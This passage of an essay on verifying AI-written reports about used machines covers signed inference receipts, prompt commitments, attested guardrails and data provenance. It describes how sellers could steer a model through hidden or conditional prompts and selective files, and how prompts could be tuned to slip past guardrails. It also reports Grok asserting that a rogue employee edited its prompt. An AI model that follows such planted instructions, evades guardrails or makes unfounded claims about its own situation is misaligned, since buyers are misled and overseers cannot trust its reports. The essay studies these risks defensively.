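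Models don't follow such rankings reliably either. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, built 1,080 scenarios with up to five mutually exclusive instructions in each. When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model they tested followed the later lines in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss followed the policy in most cases where it acted at all. When two instructions conflicted, no more than 3% of the replies that followed one of them flagged the conflict or hedged. A buyer who has approved an honest system prompt could therefore receive a report that followed a later, contrary instruction, probably with no sign of it in the text.

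A direct test of the objection would give a model the full record of a faulty machine, order it to recommend the machine and count the refusals. None of the experiments described here did that, and the nearest results are mixed. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, models refused to write in support of potentially harmful claims but readily wrote against them, so training does make some texts hard to obtain. But a change in the input can remove a refusal. With no arguments to read, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control in 83% of Triedman and Shmatikov's trials. Across the issues it had tended to avoid, it stopped declining once the input contained arguments, even balanced ones. GPT-4o's slanted histories suggest that a model will also adopt a framing on request when the facts stay accurate. These results don't show how often a current model would obey a seller's order to mislead a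 buyer.

Even if a model always refused such orders, the seller could still mislead the buyer by selecting true evidence, which requires no false statement from the model. If the seller withholds the two failed inspections out of five, as in the earlier example, and asks a neutral question, the model's summary can be accurate to the file and still mislead the buyer. Training can stop the model from misdescribing its inputs, but the seller still decides what they contain. If a selective file works as well as a dishonest prompt, blocking dishonest prompts doesn't lower A*, the highest chance of a sale the seller can achieve with any input.

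*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) offers a way to measure this gap. It scores each document by which side of a claim it supports, then compares the average for all available documents with the average for those an AI research agent opened. If a passed inspection counts as +1 and a failed one as −1, the machine's five inspections average +0.2, but the three in the seller's file average +1. In the study, the agents' own searches determine which documents they read, and a report can be faithful to those documents while departing from what the available evidence supports. A seller can produce the same gap deliberately by choosing which inspections to put in the file.

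This reply has stronger evidence behind it than the objection does, but most of that evidence concerns matters of opinion. A model assessing a machine might add a warning for the buyer that the machine's file included no inspection after March. The prompts in *MillStone* forced a choice between two positions, so the study couldn't measure how often a model would add such a warning unprompted. The models it tested also date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may be more careful.

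Selection also works only if the faulty machine has some favourable documents. Suppose inspectors have examined every machine five times, sound machines always pass, and faulty ones pass half the time. The model recommends any machine whose file contains three passes and no failures, and the buyer sees only the recommendation. Half of the faulty machines have at least three passes, so their sellers can get a recommendation by withholding the failures. Only 46% of recommended machines are then sound, and the buyer declines them all. If faulty machines pass only a quarter of the time, about 10% of them have at least three passes. Then 81% of recommended machines are sound, and the buyer can rely on the report even though sellers still hide their failures.

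## Receipts that tie an answer to its inputs

A receipt is a signed record of one answer that contains hashes of the model, the request and the response. The buyer can hash the inputs that the seller discloses and check the result against the receipt, rather than take the seller's word for what the model read. How much this protects the buyer depends on which inputs the software hashed and whether the model read the same text that the software hashed.

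### A worked example

Suppose the seller gives the model a system prompt S ("You are an independent inspector. List every fault before making a recommendation."), a set D of five service records in date order, and a question Q ("Is this machine fit for use?"). The settings P are a temperature of 0 and a limit of 600 tokens. The model writes an answer A.

The software in the protected environment hashes these five parts separately. For the records, it hashes each one and then hashes the list of results, so that h_D = H(H(d₁), …, H(d₅)). It combines the five hashes with the hash w of the weights and a nonce n from the buyer:

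c = H(w, n, h_S, h_D, h_Q, h_P, h_A).

Then it signs c with the key that the attestation ties to this environment. The receipt consists of the signature and the seven values inside the brackets.

The buyer checks the signature, then hashes everything the seller has disclosed and compares the results with the values in the receipt. If the seller changes one word of the system prompt, h_S no longer matches. The seller can't replace h_S with the hash of the altered prompt, because that would change c, and the signing key never leaves the environment.

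The table compares this receipt with a weaker one that covers the model, the nonce, the question and the answer, but no other input. In each row, the seller misdescribes one thing.

| Shown to the buyer | What really happened | All five parts hashed | Only question and answer hashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system prompt above | The prompt also said "Leave out repaired faults" | Detected | Passes |
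| Five records | The model read four of them | Detected | Passes |
| Records in date order | The best inspection came last | Detected | Passes |
| Temperature 0 | Temperature 1.5 | Detected | Passes |
| "Is this machine fit for use?" | "Why is this machine fit for use?" | Detected | Detected |
| "Recommended" | The model wrote "Recommended after repairs" | Detected | Detected |

With the weaker receipt, the seller can ask a neutral question and put any slant into the system prompt or the file. Neither receipt detects a forged record if the seller gives the same forgery to both the model and the buyer.

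Because each input has its own hash, the seller can withhold a record that names a customer and the buyer can still check the system prompt and the question. A single hash of all the inputs joined would detect the same changes, but the buyer would need every input in full to recompute it. With separate hashes, the buyer can also compare h_S in two receipts to see whether both reports used the same system prompt.

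The software also has to mark where each part ends. EigenAI, an inference service, signs a network number, the model's name, the text of all the messages and the output. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes these as joined with no separators. Suppose the seller's question ends with "The machine is sound." and the model replies "It needs no further tests." The seller could present both sentences as the model's answer, and the signature would still verify because the joined text would be identical. Hashing each part separately or writing each part's length in front of it prevents this.

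### The Attested Inference Receipt

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for receipts. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) circulates and that may never become a standard. The latest version appears to be the one dated 5 July 2026.

Software in the protected environment writes and signs an AIR receipt after each answer. The receipt is usually smaller than a kilobyte and has 16 required fields. The buyer can check three of them directly.

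The model_hash field identifies the model's stored files, and the buyer compares it with the hash the developer published. The model in memory can differ slightly from those files, for instance because the software rounded the weights to save space. The receipt also contains the model's name in plain text, but the operator can write any name there.

The request_hash field covers the whole request as one string of bytes, and response_hash does the same for the response. If the seller sends the system prompt, records, question and temperature together in one request, request_hash covers them all. But if the service adds a system prompt or retrieves documents after the request arrives, request_hash may cover little more than the question. Other proposals also use one hash for the request, including the August draft *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026).

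The receipt can also contain a nonce, a number the buyer chooses, which prevents the seller from reusing last year's favourable report. This protects only the buyer, because a bank that sees the receipt later can't tell when the buyer chose the number. The receipt also has a date, but it comes from the software's clock, which on Amazon's Nitro platform is the host machine's clock.

All of this assumes, as Tsyrulnikov states, that the signing software hashes the data it really processed and fills in the other fields accurately. A malicious program can produce a correctly formatted and signed receipt for an answer that no model wrote. The buyer therefore has to know which program holds the signing key and have reason to trust that program.

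Even honest software may hash something other than what the model reads. Tsyrulnikov warns that the software decides what counts as the request, which may differ from the processed text that reaches the model. Suppose the seller submits 400 pages of maintenance logs and the software drops the last 50 because they exceed the model's limit. A hash of the request as it arrived would still cover all 400 pages, so the buyer would wrongly believe that the model had considered a failed inspection recorded on page 390.

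Tsyrulnikov suggests that a future version could contain separate hashes for the user's input, the system prompt, the retrieved context and a log of tool calls and their results, much as in the worked example. It could also include the decoding settings and the hash of the previous receipt, which would link the turns of a conversation. The draft specifies none of these fields and sets no date for them. They would still depend on the same software to record them accurately. A buyer could reject a receipt that listed the wrong temperature, but couldn't confirm the listed temperature by rerunning the model, because production hardware doesn't reproduce results bit for bit.

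In the present version, a receipt refers only to the attestation of the main processor, so the buyer has to check the graphics processor separately. Tsyrulnikov's own software, which is at the demonstration stage, fully links a receipt to the hardware on Nitro but not yet on Intel's TDX, which isolates whole virtual machines.

### Signing the prompt, inputs and output together

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, have built a system that already treats the system prompt as a separate item. They designed it for people who want a model to work on their combined data without showing that data to one another, such as two banks comparing lists of suspicious accounts. It produces three linked signatures:

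σ_M = Sign(H(weights), nonce)

σ_in = Sign(H(input), nonce)

σ_inf = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, y), nonce)

Here π is the system prompt and y is the output. Duddu and He call the second signature an input commitment and the third a proof of inference. The third covers the other two, so it becomes invalid if anyone changes the model or an input. The software hashes the copy of the input already in protected memory, so no one can swap the input between hashing and use. Anyone who holds the inputs can recompute the hashes. For a private system prompt, Duddu and He assume its owner has published a hash commitment.

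The formula has no term for the decoding settings, so a buyer would have to find them in the measured code. Later, a second model checks each output for private information, and a third rewrites any output that contains some. The rewritten text has its own signature, which covers the third model, the earlier proof and the new text, but the formula doesn't list the rewriting instructions, so the buyer would have to find those in the code too. A seller who could alter those instructions could turn a cautious report into an enthusiastic one.

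Duddu and He tested the system on a server with Intel TDX and one Nvidia H100 graphics processor in confidential mode, and collected attestations from both. They used three openly published models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B). Hashing the weights took 58 to 65 seconds, which the software does only once, at startup. When several parties asked questions about one private document, hashing and hardware attestation added between 0.07% and 0.13% to the running time. The overhead fell to between 0.003% and 0.005% when the hardware attested the environment's signing key once and that key signed everything afterwards.

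These percentages may understate the overhead, because the running time seems to include the check for private information, which takes 8.6 seconds, while the answer itself takes about two or three. But the added time is also small in absolute terms. In a task with two parties, it was 9 to 11 milliseconds per party, or about half a per cent of a two-second answer. With six parties, it was below 7 milliseconds per party.

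The cost per party falls because one signature can cover many answers. Suppose a service writes reports for four buyers, A to D. It hashes each report together with its request, giving L_A, L_B, L_C and L_D. Then it hashes these in pairs and signs only the hash at the top of the resulting Merkle tree:

root = H(H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D)).

Buyer C receives L_D and H(L_A, L_B), computes L_C from its own report and request, then recomputes the root and checks the signature. If the software mixes a random value into each L, buyer C learns nothing about the other reports. The number of extra hashes each buyer needs grows slowly, reaching only ten for 1,024 reports.

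### Signatures from a model provider

AIR and the Trusted Model Environment both need software running in a protected environment. Many sellers would instead send their request to a commercial model over the internet. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that the provider, or a gateway in front of it, add a signed object containing hashes of the request and the output to each response, leaving the rest of the response unchanged. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. Almost 46% of the services tested failed checks of the model's identity.

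Under AEX, the client chooses whether the hash covers the entire request, all but certain fields, or only certain fields. This lets a gateway add something harmless, such as a tracking number, without breaking the match. But in the machine example the client is the seller. In the most common interface for chat models, the system prompt and the question are in the same field, so a seller who left out that field would leave both unsigned. The provider also hashes the choice of fields, so a buyer who recomputes the hash can tell which fields it covers and can refuse a receipt that leaves out the messages.

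AEX also allows for intermediaries that rewrite requests. Each one signs a statement that links the hash of the request it received to the hash of the one it passed on. The buyer learns that a named intermediary changed the request, but can't tell from the hashes what it added.

Guan states that AEX doesn't prove which weights ran, or that the provider added no hidden prompt, retrieved document or policy text. A buyer who trusts the provider gets good evidence that the seller hasn't altered the request or the response, but has only the provider's word for everything behind the interface. The signatures add little delay. In 100 test runs, the median time to verify a response was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario, though Guan ran these on a single machine with a simulator in place of a real model.

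### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows which model produced an output without relying on special hardware or on the provider's honesty. Whoever runs the model also computes a mathematical proof that the output follows from particular weights and a particular input. Checking the proof is much easier than producing it, and the checker doesn't need to see the weights.

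Producing the proof is still slow. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved complete outputs from GPT-2, a 2019 model, at about 174 tokens per minute, and from Google's Gemma 3 at about 86. At the second rate, a 500-token report would take almost six minutes to prove. Verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Proving speeds are improving quickly, and Gailly and colleagues report that their system is 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier ones. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute, or about 16 seconds for the same report. However, both models are small by 2026 standards.

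Like attestation, such a proof leaves the seller free to choose the inputs. A seller could prove that a model produced "Recommended" from an input that included an instruction to recommend the machine. The buyer would still need to see the instruction or know which program assembled the input.

### The code that assembles the prompt

The model reads x = g(S, D, Q), where the function g is the program that assembles the prompt. The receipt contains hashes of S, D and Q but not of x, so the buyer needs to know g.

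The program could hash all the parts correctly and then add a line at the end, "Recommend this machine." Every hash in the five-part receipt would still match. The model might well follow the extra line, since the Qwen models that Laddha and colleagues tested mostly followed later lines over an earlier policy. Adding more fields to the receipt wouldn't help, because the same program fills them in.

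Suppose the buyer has read g and knows from the attestation that this exact program ran. The program contains the system prompt, fixes the temperature at 0 and passes the seller's request to the model unchanged. The receipt then needs only a hash of the request, because the measurement fixes everything else. The buyer gains more from knowing the program than from a more detailed receipt.

The code therefore has to be open as well as measured. Phala, a company that sells access to models through an attested gateway, tries to provide both. According to Phala's *Attestation*, the gateway's attestation ties the keys that sign receipts to the measured software. The attestation also includes the source repository, the exact version of the code and the hash of the packaged program, so users can compare them with a release they trust. Phala also lists what an auditor should examine, including how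 the gateway builds the record of events in each receipt.

According to Phala's *Receipts and Sessions*, a receipt shows that the exact bytes of the request and response match the hashes it contains. It also records whether the gateway verified the service that ran the model. A user who hasn't checked the gateway's code can conclude little from either the matching hashes or the verification record.

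On Intel TDX, an AIR receipt must include measurements that describe the platform, but those that identify the application are optional, and the software that writes the receipt controls which are included. Tsyrulnikov therefore tells verifiers to reject a receipt without the measurements that identify the application.

The other detail is the template that joins the messages and inserts markers between them. It usually comes with the model's files, and some templates add a default system prompt if the request has none. A hash of the weights alone doesn't cover the template. AIR lets the software instead hash a list of all the model's files, which can include the template.

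Somebody competent still has to read the code, which is more realistic for a short program that only assembles prompts than for all the software needed to run a large model. A used-machine buyer would probably rely on an auditor or a trade association to do this, and would need to know only that the measurement was on that organization's list of approved programs.

### Tools and outside model services

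Many AI systems now search databases, open web pages or run calculations while they prepare a report. Each result becomes a new input that arrives after the original request. An AIR receipt covers one run of the model, so a report that needed four rounds of tool calls would come with five receipts. With the full text of all five requests, the buyer could check that each request after the first contained the previous response, and could read what each tool had returned.

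But the hash of a tool's result shows only what the model was given. If the seller runs the database, the seller can make it return a clean service history. Phala warns its customers that its gateway does not verify tools, browser automation or the servers that connect models to outside data. Receipts for the tool calls themselves may not help either. One IETF draft proposes signed records of decisions to let an AI system use a tool. These records contain the tool's name, the decision and the time, but deliberately omit the content of the request. They could show the buyer that the model had permission to search the service database, but not what it searched for.

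A similar gap appears when the measured program sends the request to a model running elsewhere. Phala says its gateway checks the outside service first and refuses to forward the request if the check fails. But according to Phala, only some providers supply evidence about the model instance itself, while others supply it only for a router or broker that passes requests on. With only that evidence, the buyer doesn't know which weights produced the answer.

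An outside model can also shape a report that an attested model writes. The seller could have its own model, trained to praise machines, write an assessment, then give that assessment to the attested model to summarise. The receipt would correctly identify the attested model as the author of the summary. To detect this, the buyer would have to see the source document and know who or what wrote it.

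## System prompts, published or secret

If a receipt contains a separate hash of the system prompt, the buyer can check any prompt the seller discloses against that hash, but the seller may prefer to keep the prompt secret. Some AI companies publish their prompts, but without a signature showing that their models received them. The table shows what a receiver learns about the instructions in each case.

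| | Prompt published | Prompt secret |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt bound to the answer | The exact text the model read | Whether two reports used the same text |
| Prompt not bound | What the sender claims the text was | Nothing |

If the prompt is secret and unbound, the seller can write new instructions for every machine, and the earlier result on free inputs applies. Most large services were in this position in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud disclosed no system prompts for their frontier systems, while Anthropic and xAI disclosed some.

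### Published prompts at Anthropic and xAI

Since August 2024, Anthropic has published the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, and it has promised to log changes to them. The published text omits the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, although those descriptions are also part of the model's input. The published prompts also don't apply to Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software calls the model. A seller who uses the API writes its own system prompt, so the buyer can't learn from Anthropic's disclosure what instructions the seller gave the model for its report.

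xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing its prompts after an embarrassment. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok started adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies on X, even when users had asked about something as remote as business software. According to a company statement that VentureBeat reproduced, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed xAI's review process. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

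xAI promised to post its system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not disclose the words that the person had added, who that person was or how the change had got past review. Grok told users that a rogue employee was responsible, but a model has no independent way of knowing who edited its prompt.

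The GitHub repository proved incomplete within two months. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI's explanation quoted a prompt that told the bot "You tell it like it is" and that it wasn't afraid to offend the politically correct. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text appeared nowhere in the repository's history. Outsiders learned of the gap only because xAI had quoted the missing text. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate the updates.

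Automatic updates would prevent such oversights, but outsiders would still have to trust xAI that the published prompt was the one in use. Asking the model can't confirm this either. Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt, but later added that a display fault might explain the refusal. When the model did produce a prompt, it might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search.

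An unbound prompt is therefore a claim by the sender. The claim is somewhat credible when a large company makes it, because many employees could expose a lie, but much less credible when it comes from a stranger selling one machine.

### Committing to a secret prompt

A seller may have honest reasons for secrecy, for example if it spent months writing a prompt that competitors could copy. It can still publish a hash commitment, a hash that fixes the text without revealing it. A plain hash of the prompt would not hide the text well, because many prompts are short or easy to guess. A buyer who suspected that the prompt was "Recommend this machine." could hash that sentence and compare. The seller therefore picks a long random number r, known as a salt, and publishes

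C = H(r, S),

where S is the prompt. Without r, nobody can test guesses. For each report, the seller gives r and S to the measured program in the protected environment. The program recomputes C, passes S to the model and includes C in the receipt. If the seller changes S, the receipt no longer matches the published value.

The buyer then knows that the model read the same prompt in March as in January. But the buyer can't learn anything about the content from C, and "List every fault" and "Recommend every machine" produce equally random-looking values. The seller has fixed its instructions before learning the machine's condition, as strategic commitment requires, but the buyer doesn't know what those instructions are.

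Knowing that the prompt hasn't changed is more useful when the seller has a track record. Suppose that 20 earlier recommendations came with the same C, and that 19 of the recommended machines turned out to be sound. A buyer who started out treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would expect the next recommendation to be right with probability (19 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 91%. Without C, the seller could have built that record with an honest prompt and then replaced it. The inference fails if the seller has hidden bad results, or if the prompt contains an instruction that none of the 20 files triggered.

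The seller can also reveal S and r later. A sales contract could require this if the machine proves faulty, and an arbitrator could then check that their hash matches C. A dishonest prompt would expose the seller to a penalty, which, if large and likely enough, works like the warranty discussed earlier.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

The seller could instead keep its prompt secret and attach a public check to whatever the model writes. Jin, Duan and colleagues built such a system for AI agents (models that plan tasks and use tools) in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). A guardrail is a program that inspects an agent's messages or actions and blocks those that break a rule.

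The guardrail and a surrounding program load into the protected environment first, and the hardware measures them. The developer's agent, including its system prompt, loads afterwards as a secret input that the hardware doesn't measure. The surrounding program passes all of the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. For each answer, the hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's request and the response. The guardrail's source code is public, so the user can check the measurement.

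The researchers modified the guardrail's code 10 times, and the attestation and the response 100 times each. Verification detected every change. Running in Amazon's Nitro environment made the guardrail and the agent's response 25% to 38% slower. Creating an attestation took about another 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The protected server cost $0.192 an hour, which is 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the same agent, but still trivial for someone selling an industrial machine.

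Jin and colleagues warn that the result is not proof of safety, as both tools they tested often made mistakes. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web, caught 81% of the false claims but also rejected 39% of the true ones.

Even a guardrail this inaccurate could help the buyer under favourable assumptions. Suppose that every seller submits one recommendation, and that Loki judges claims about machines as well as it judged the general-knowledge claims in the study. It passes 61% of the recommendations for sound machines and 19% of those for faulty ones. The buyer's belief after a recommendation is then

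0.3 × 0.61 / (0.3 × 0.61 + 0.7 × 0.19) = 58%,

which is enough for a sale. But if sellers can reword a rejected recommendation and submit it up to three times, with the same independent chance of passing each time, the figure falls to 46% and the buyer declines. Loki would also do much worse in practice, because the web rarely has anything on the condition of a particular used machine.

A determined seller can study the guardrail's public code and write a secret prompt that steers the model around it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets past its guardrail and gives users false advice with a valid proof attached. They also warn that an agent able to run commands inside the protected environment could bypass the guardrail entirely, and suggest letting developers load only text. In their experiments, the agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the protected environment,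 so the proof did not cover its weights.

### Testing a secret prompt

Property attestation lets a reader learn something about the secret prompt itself. The hardware signs evidence that a text, model or data set has some property, without revealing the item. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the technique to large language models. Its software measures an operation, such as a model evaluation, along with the operation's inputs and outputs. The reader compares these measurements with reference values from an authority they trust. On Intel and Nvidia hardware, the measurements added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

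The same method could produce a signed verdict on a prompt. A measured program would take S and r, check that they match C, examine S, and sign a statement containing C and the result. The buyer would then check that the receipt for the seller's report contains the same C.

A second model could check whether S favours a recommendation. The result would mean little to buyers unless they knew which judge model was used and what questions it was given. But a seller with the same information could run its own copy of the judge model and revise S until it passed, or add a sentence to S that makes the judge model rate it as fair. Jin and colleagues found this weakness in public guardrails.

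The program could instead test what the prompt does, without the buyer needing to see it. An auditor supplies the files of 50 sound machines and 50 faulty ones, and the program runs the attested model with S on all of them. Suppose the model recommends 49 of the sound machines and 10 of the faulty ones. If the seller's files are similar to the auditor's and the seller hasn't tampered with them, a recommendation raises the buyer's belief that the machine is sound to 68%.

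The seller must not know the test files when it commits to C, because it could otherwise write a prompt that recognises them, just as some cars recognised an emissions test. The test also has to be large. If it includes only 20 faulty machines and the pass mark allows the model to recommend up to five, a prompt that makes the model recommend half of all faulty machines would pass about 2% of the time. A seller who tried 34 such prompts would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one passing. With 100 faulty machines and a limit of 25, each prompt's chance of passing falls below one in a million.

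Each method can also catch problems the other misses, so an auditor would benefit from using both and repeating them whenever C changes. A test with ordinary files won't trigger an instruction that depends on a rare phrase, but a judge reading the prompt might notice the phrase. Testing can measure the unexpected effects of wording that a judge might see nothing wrong with.

### Reading a bound prompt

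If the prompt is bound and published, the buyer has the exact text. If the weights are also published, the buyer can run the same model and prompt on machines whose condition it already knows. This is the strongest of the four positions, but the seller can still influence the result in several ways.

The prompt may contain a conditional instruction, such as "If the file shows an overhaul in the past two years, treat earlier faults as resolved." This sounds reasonable, and a seller can register it long before it has a machine to sell. If the seller later learns that a machine is faulty, it can trigger the instruction by adding a record of a cheap overhaul to the file. A careful buyer can ask for proof of the overhaul, but only if they can read the instruction and not just a hash.

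A prompt's wording can also have effects that a reader wouldn't predict. In July 2025 Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that it was Grok 4, built by xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. On this account, the model needed no instruction to consult Musk. In response, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

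Shortly before the antisemitic posts, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompts telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. According to techyes, a technology news site, xAI had removed the line by the Tuesday evening. The timing suggests that the line contributed to the posts, but this is weak evidence because xAI's explanation named other causes.

Some prompts also have fields that software fills in at run time. One file in xAI's repository is a template of this kind. A seller's template might read "Assess the following machine. Notes from the service manager: [notes]". If the receipt covers only the template, the seller can write "Rebuilt last month, treat as new" in the notes without changing the hash. If it covers only the completed prompt, the hash differs for every machine and never matches the registered template. The receipt therefore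 has to include separate hashes of the template and the values, and the buyer has to see both.

The code that fills in the variable parts of a prompt matters too. xAI said the root cause of the July posts was a change to software upstream of the bot, which left Grok open to influence from users' existing posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. Publishing the fixed part of the prompt would not have revealed the change.

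### Choosing among registered prompts

A seller can also register several honest prompts and choose between them after learning the facts. Suppose the seller instructs the model to concentrate on wear in one prompt and on service history in another. With either prompt, the model recommends every sound machine and 30% of the faulty ones, and its errors under the two prompts are independent. If only one prompt is available, the buyer's belief that a recommended machine is sound is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), or 59%, and the buyer gains 0.09 on average.

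If the seller can try both prompts, a faulty machine gets at least one recommendation with probability 1 − 0.7², or 51%. The buyer's belief that the machine isn't faulty should then be 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.51), or 46%, and it should decline. A buyer who doesn't know about the second prompt would still believe 59%, buy the machine and lose 0.057 on average. Nothing in the report or its receipt would look wrong, because the model did read a fair prompt that the seller had registered in advance.

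Requiring the seller to register a single prompt before it learns the machine's condition prevents this, and also stops the seller from writing a new prompt for a particular machine. The buyer can enforce the rule by announcing which registered prompt it will accept. If the prompts are secret, the register has to show how many commitments each seller has made. A seller could still register a second prompt through another company, or register a revised one and wait until it takes effect before selling the machine.

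The rule doesn't stop conditional instructions, because the seller can trigger them later through the file. It stops run-time fields only if the template has no field that the seller can fill freely. The seller can still look for wording with hidden effects before registering, but can't tailor it to the faults of one machine. Since earlier experiments found that small changes of prompt matter most in borderline cases, losing the chance to tailor the wording should put the seller at some disadvantage.

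### Disclosure rules

US procurement guidance says agencies may ask about the system prompt. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

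The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. They must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users and a way to report biased outputs. If an agency needs more assurance, it may request further information, including system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. It may also ask a reseller about system prompts that the reseller has added to another company's model.

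The guidance says agencies may decide they need this extra information for models that serve the public. The General Services Administration could therefore ask Google and xAI about the prompts behind America.gov. But the list concerns what vendors tell agencies and doesn't require an agency to publish instructions it writes itself. An article in Lawfare criticised the guidance for giving vendors too much freedom over what to provide and letting them evaluate their own performance.

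The guidance is in force until 11 December 2027, unless the budget office's director decides otherwise. In May, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter that made the guidance department-wide procurement policy. In Europe, companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

In its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission argues that a company may be deceiving consumers, in breach of existing law, if it distorts an AI system's output to serve undisclosed ideological aims. According to aicentral, in *The Hidden Agenda*, the proposal applies whatever the company's motive, but not to errors that result from technical limitations. The commission approved the proposal for public comment by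 two votes to none. Comments closed on 31 July, and the official record still gave no effective date at the end of August.

A company could avoid the charge through disclosure, but the commission wants a prominent warning rather than the text of a prompt. The National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* quotes a requirement to "clearly and conspicuously dispel the notion" that the system aims for the best possible answer. Companies can't put this only in their terms of service. Publishing the prompt on GitHub probably wouldn't be enough either, since few users would see it.

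It may be hard to prove that a company has distorted a model's output, because there may be no neutral output to compare it with. GPT-4o's historical summaries, for example, shifted readers' opinions even under the default prompt. A rule requiring companies to disclose particular instructions would not need a neutral baseline.

Neither the procurement guidance nor the published summaries of the commission's proposal call for evidence that a disclosed prompt is the one the model receives. The proposal concerns companies that market AI systems, and the seller in the example markets a machine. Even a final version might therefore not apply to the seller's prompt, though ordinary law on deceptive sales claims might.

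## Retrieved documents: forgery and omission

The system prompt contains the model's instructions, but its information about the machine comes from documents. A receipt containing a hash of the file proves that the model read exactly the documents the buyer sees. The receipt doesn't prove that the documents are authentic or that none are missing from the file, so the buyer needs separate evidence for each.

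### Proving where a document came from

The simplest proof of authenticity is a signature from whoever issued the document. An inspection company can sign each certificate with a private key, and the program that assembles the model's input can reject any certificate whose signature fails. The signature has to cover the machine's serial number and the date as well as the result, or the seller could attach a certificate for a better machine. The buyer must still trust the inspection company to record what it saw and to guard its key, but no longer has to trust the seller's copy.

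Few sources sign what they publish. Juels and Koushanfar (2024) note in *Props for Machine-Learning Security* that a standard format for signed web data exists and is spreading for login credentials, but that most data behind logins isn't in that format.

When the seller opens the manufacturer's service portal over an ordinary encrypted connection, the seller knows that the page is genuine but can't prove it to anyone else. The browser uses TLS, the protocol behind https web addresses. The server proves its identity at the start, and the two sides then agree on secret keys that encrypt and authenticate everything they exchange. Because the seller's computer holds the same keys as the server, it could produce a false page that passes every check.

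TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, is designed to prevent the seller from forging a website's reply by splitting the seller's end of the connection with a second party, the notary. Each holds a share of the keys, and they compute the messages to the server jointly. The seller has to commit to the server's encrypted reply before learning enough to forge one. The notary then signs a statement about the session, normally without having seen the page, and the seller reveals the relevant parts. A buyer who relies on that signature has to trust the notary not to collude with the seller, but can avoid this by acting as the notary, which leaves only the website to trust.

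*DECO* (2019) adds zero-knowledge proofs, so the seller can prove a statement about the page, such as "the latest inspection was a pass", without revealing the previous owner's name. It works with any website that runs standard TLS and doesn't need the website's cooperation or trusted hardware. But the verifier has to take part while the connection is open, so a later buyer must trust whoever acted as verifier.

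A program in a protected environment can also open the connection itself, so the keys never reach the seller. Juels and Koushanfar propose feeding data authenticated in any of these ways to a model whose identity the reader can also check. They call this a protected pipeline, or prop. In their example, a loan applicant fetches statements from a bank, runs the lender's model on them and sends the lender only the decision, with a proof that it follows from genuine statements. Secrecy matters less in a machine sale. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a transparent variant that needs to protect only the integrity of the data and the computation, both of which may be public.

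*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) builds a pipeline of this kind to issue credentials, using Intel and Nvidia hardware. The user supplies login details, and the measured program fetches pages from a list of approved sources. The program then inserts the pages into a fixed prompt, runs the model, and signs the answer together with the prompt and a record of the sources. The prototype handles financial, health, email and code data. A machine buyer could choose to accept only credentials that use a prompt the buyer has approved and name the manufacturer's portal as the source.

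That buyer would still be trusting several parties. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the websites don't fabricate data for the user. Their prototype runs in Google's cloud, where Google, rather than Intel, signs the statement about the measured software. Google's build service also certifies that this software matches the published source code, though anyone could check this themselves if the build were reproducible. An authentic record may also be false because an inspector was careless or bribed, and nothing in the pipeline tests for that.

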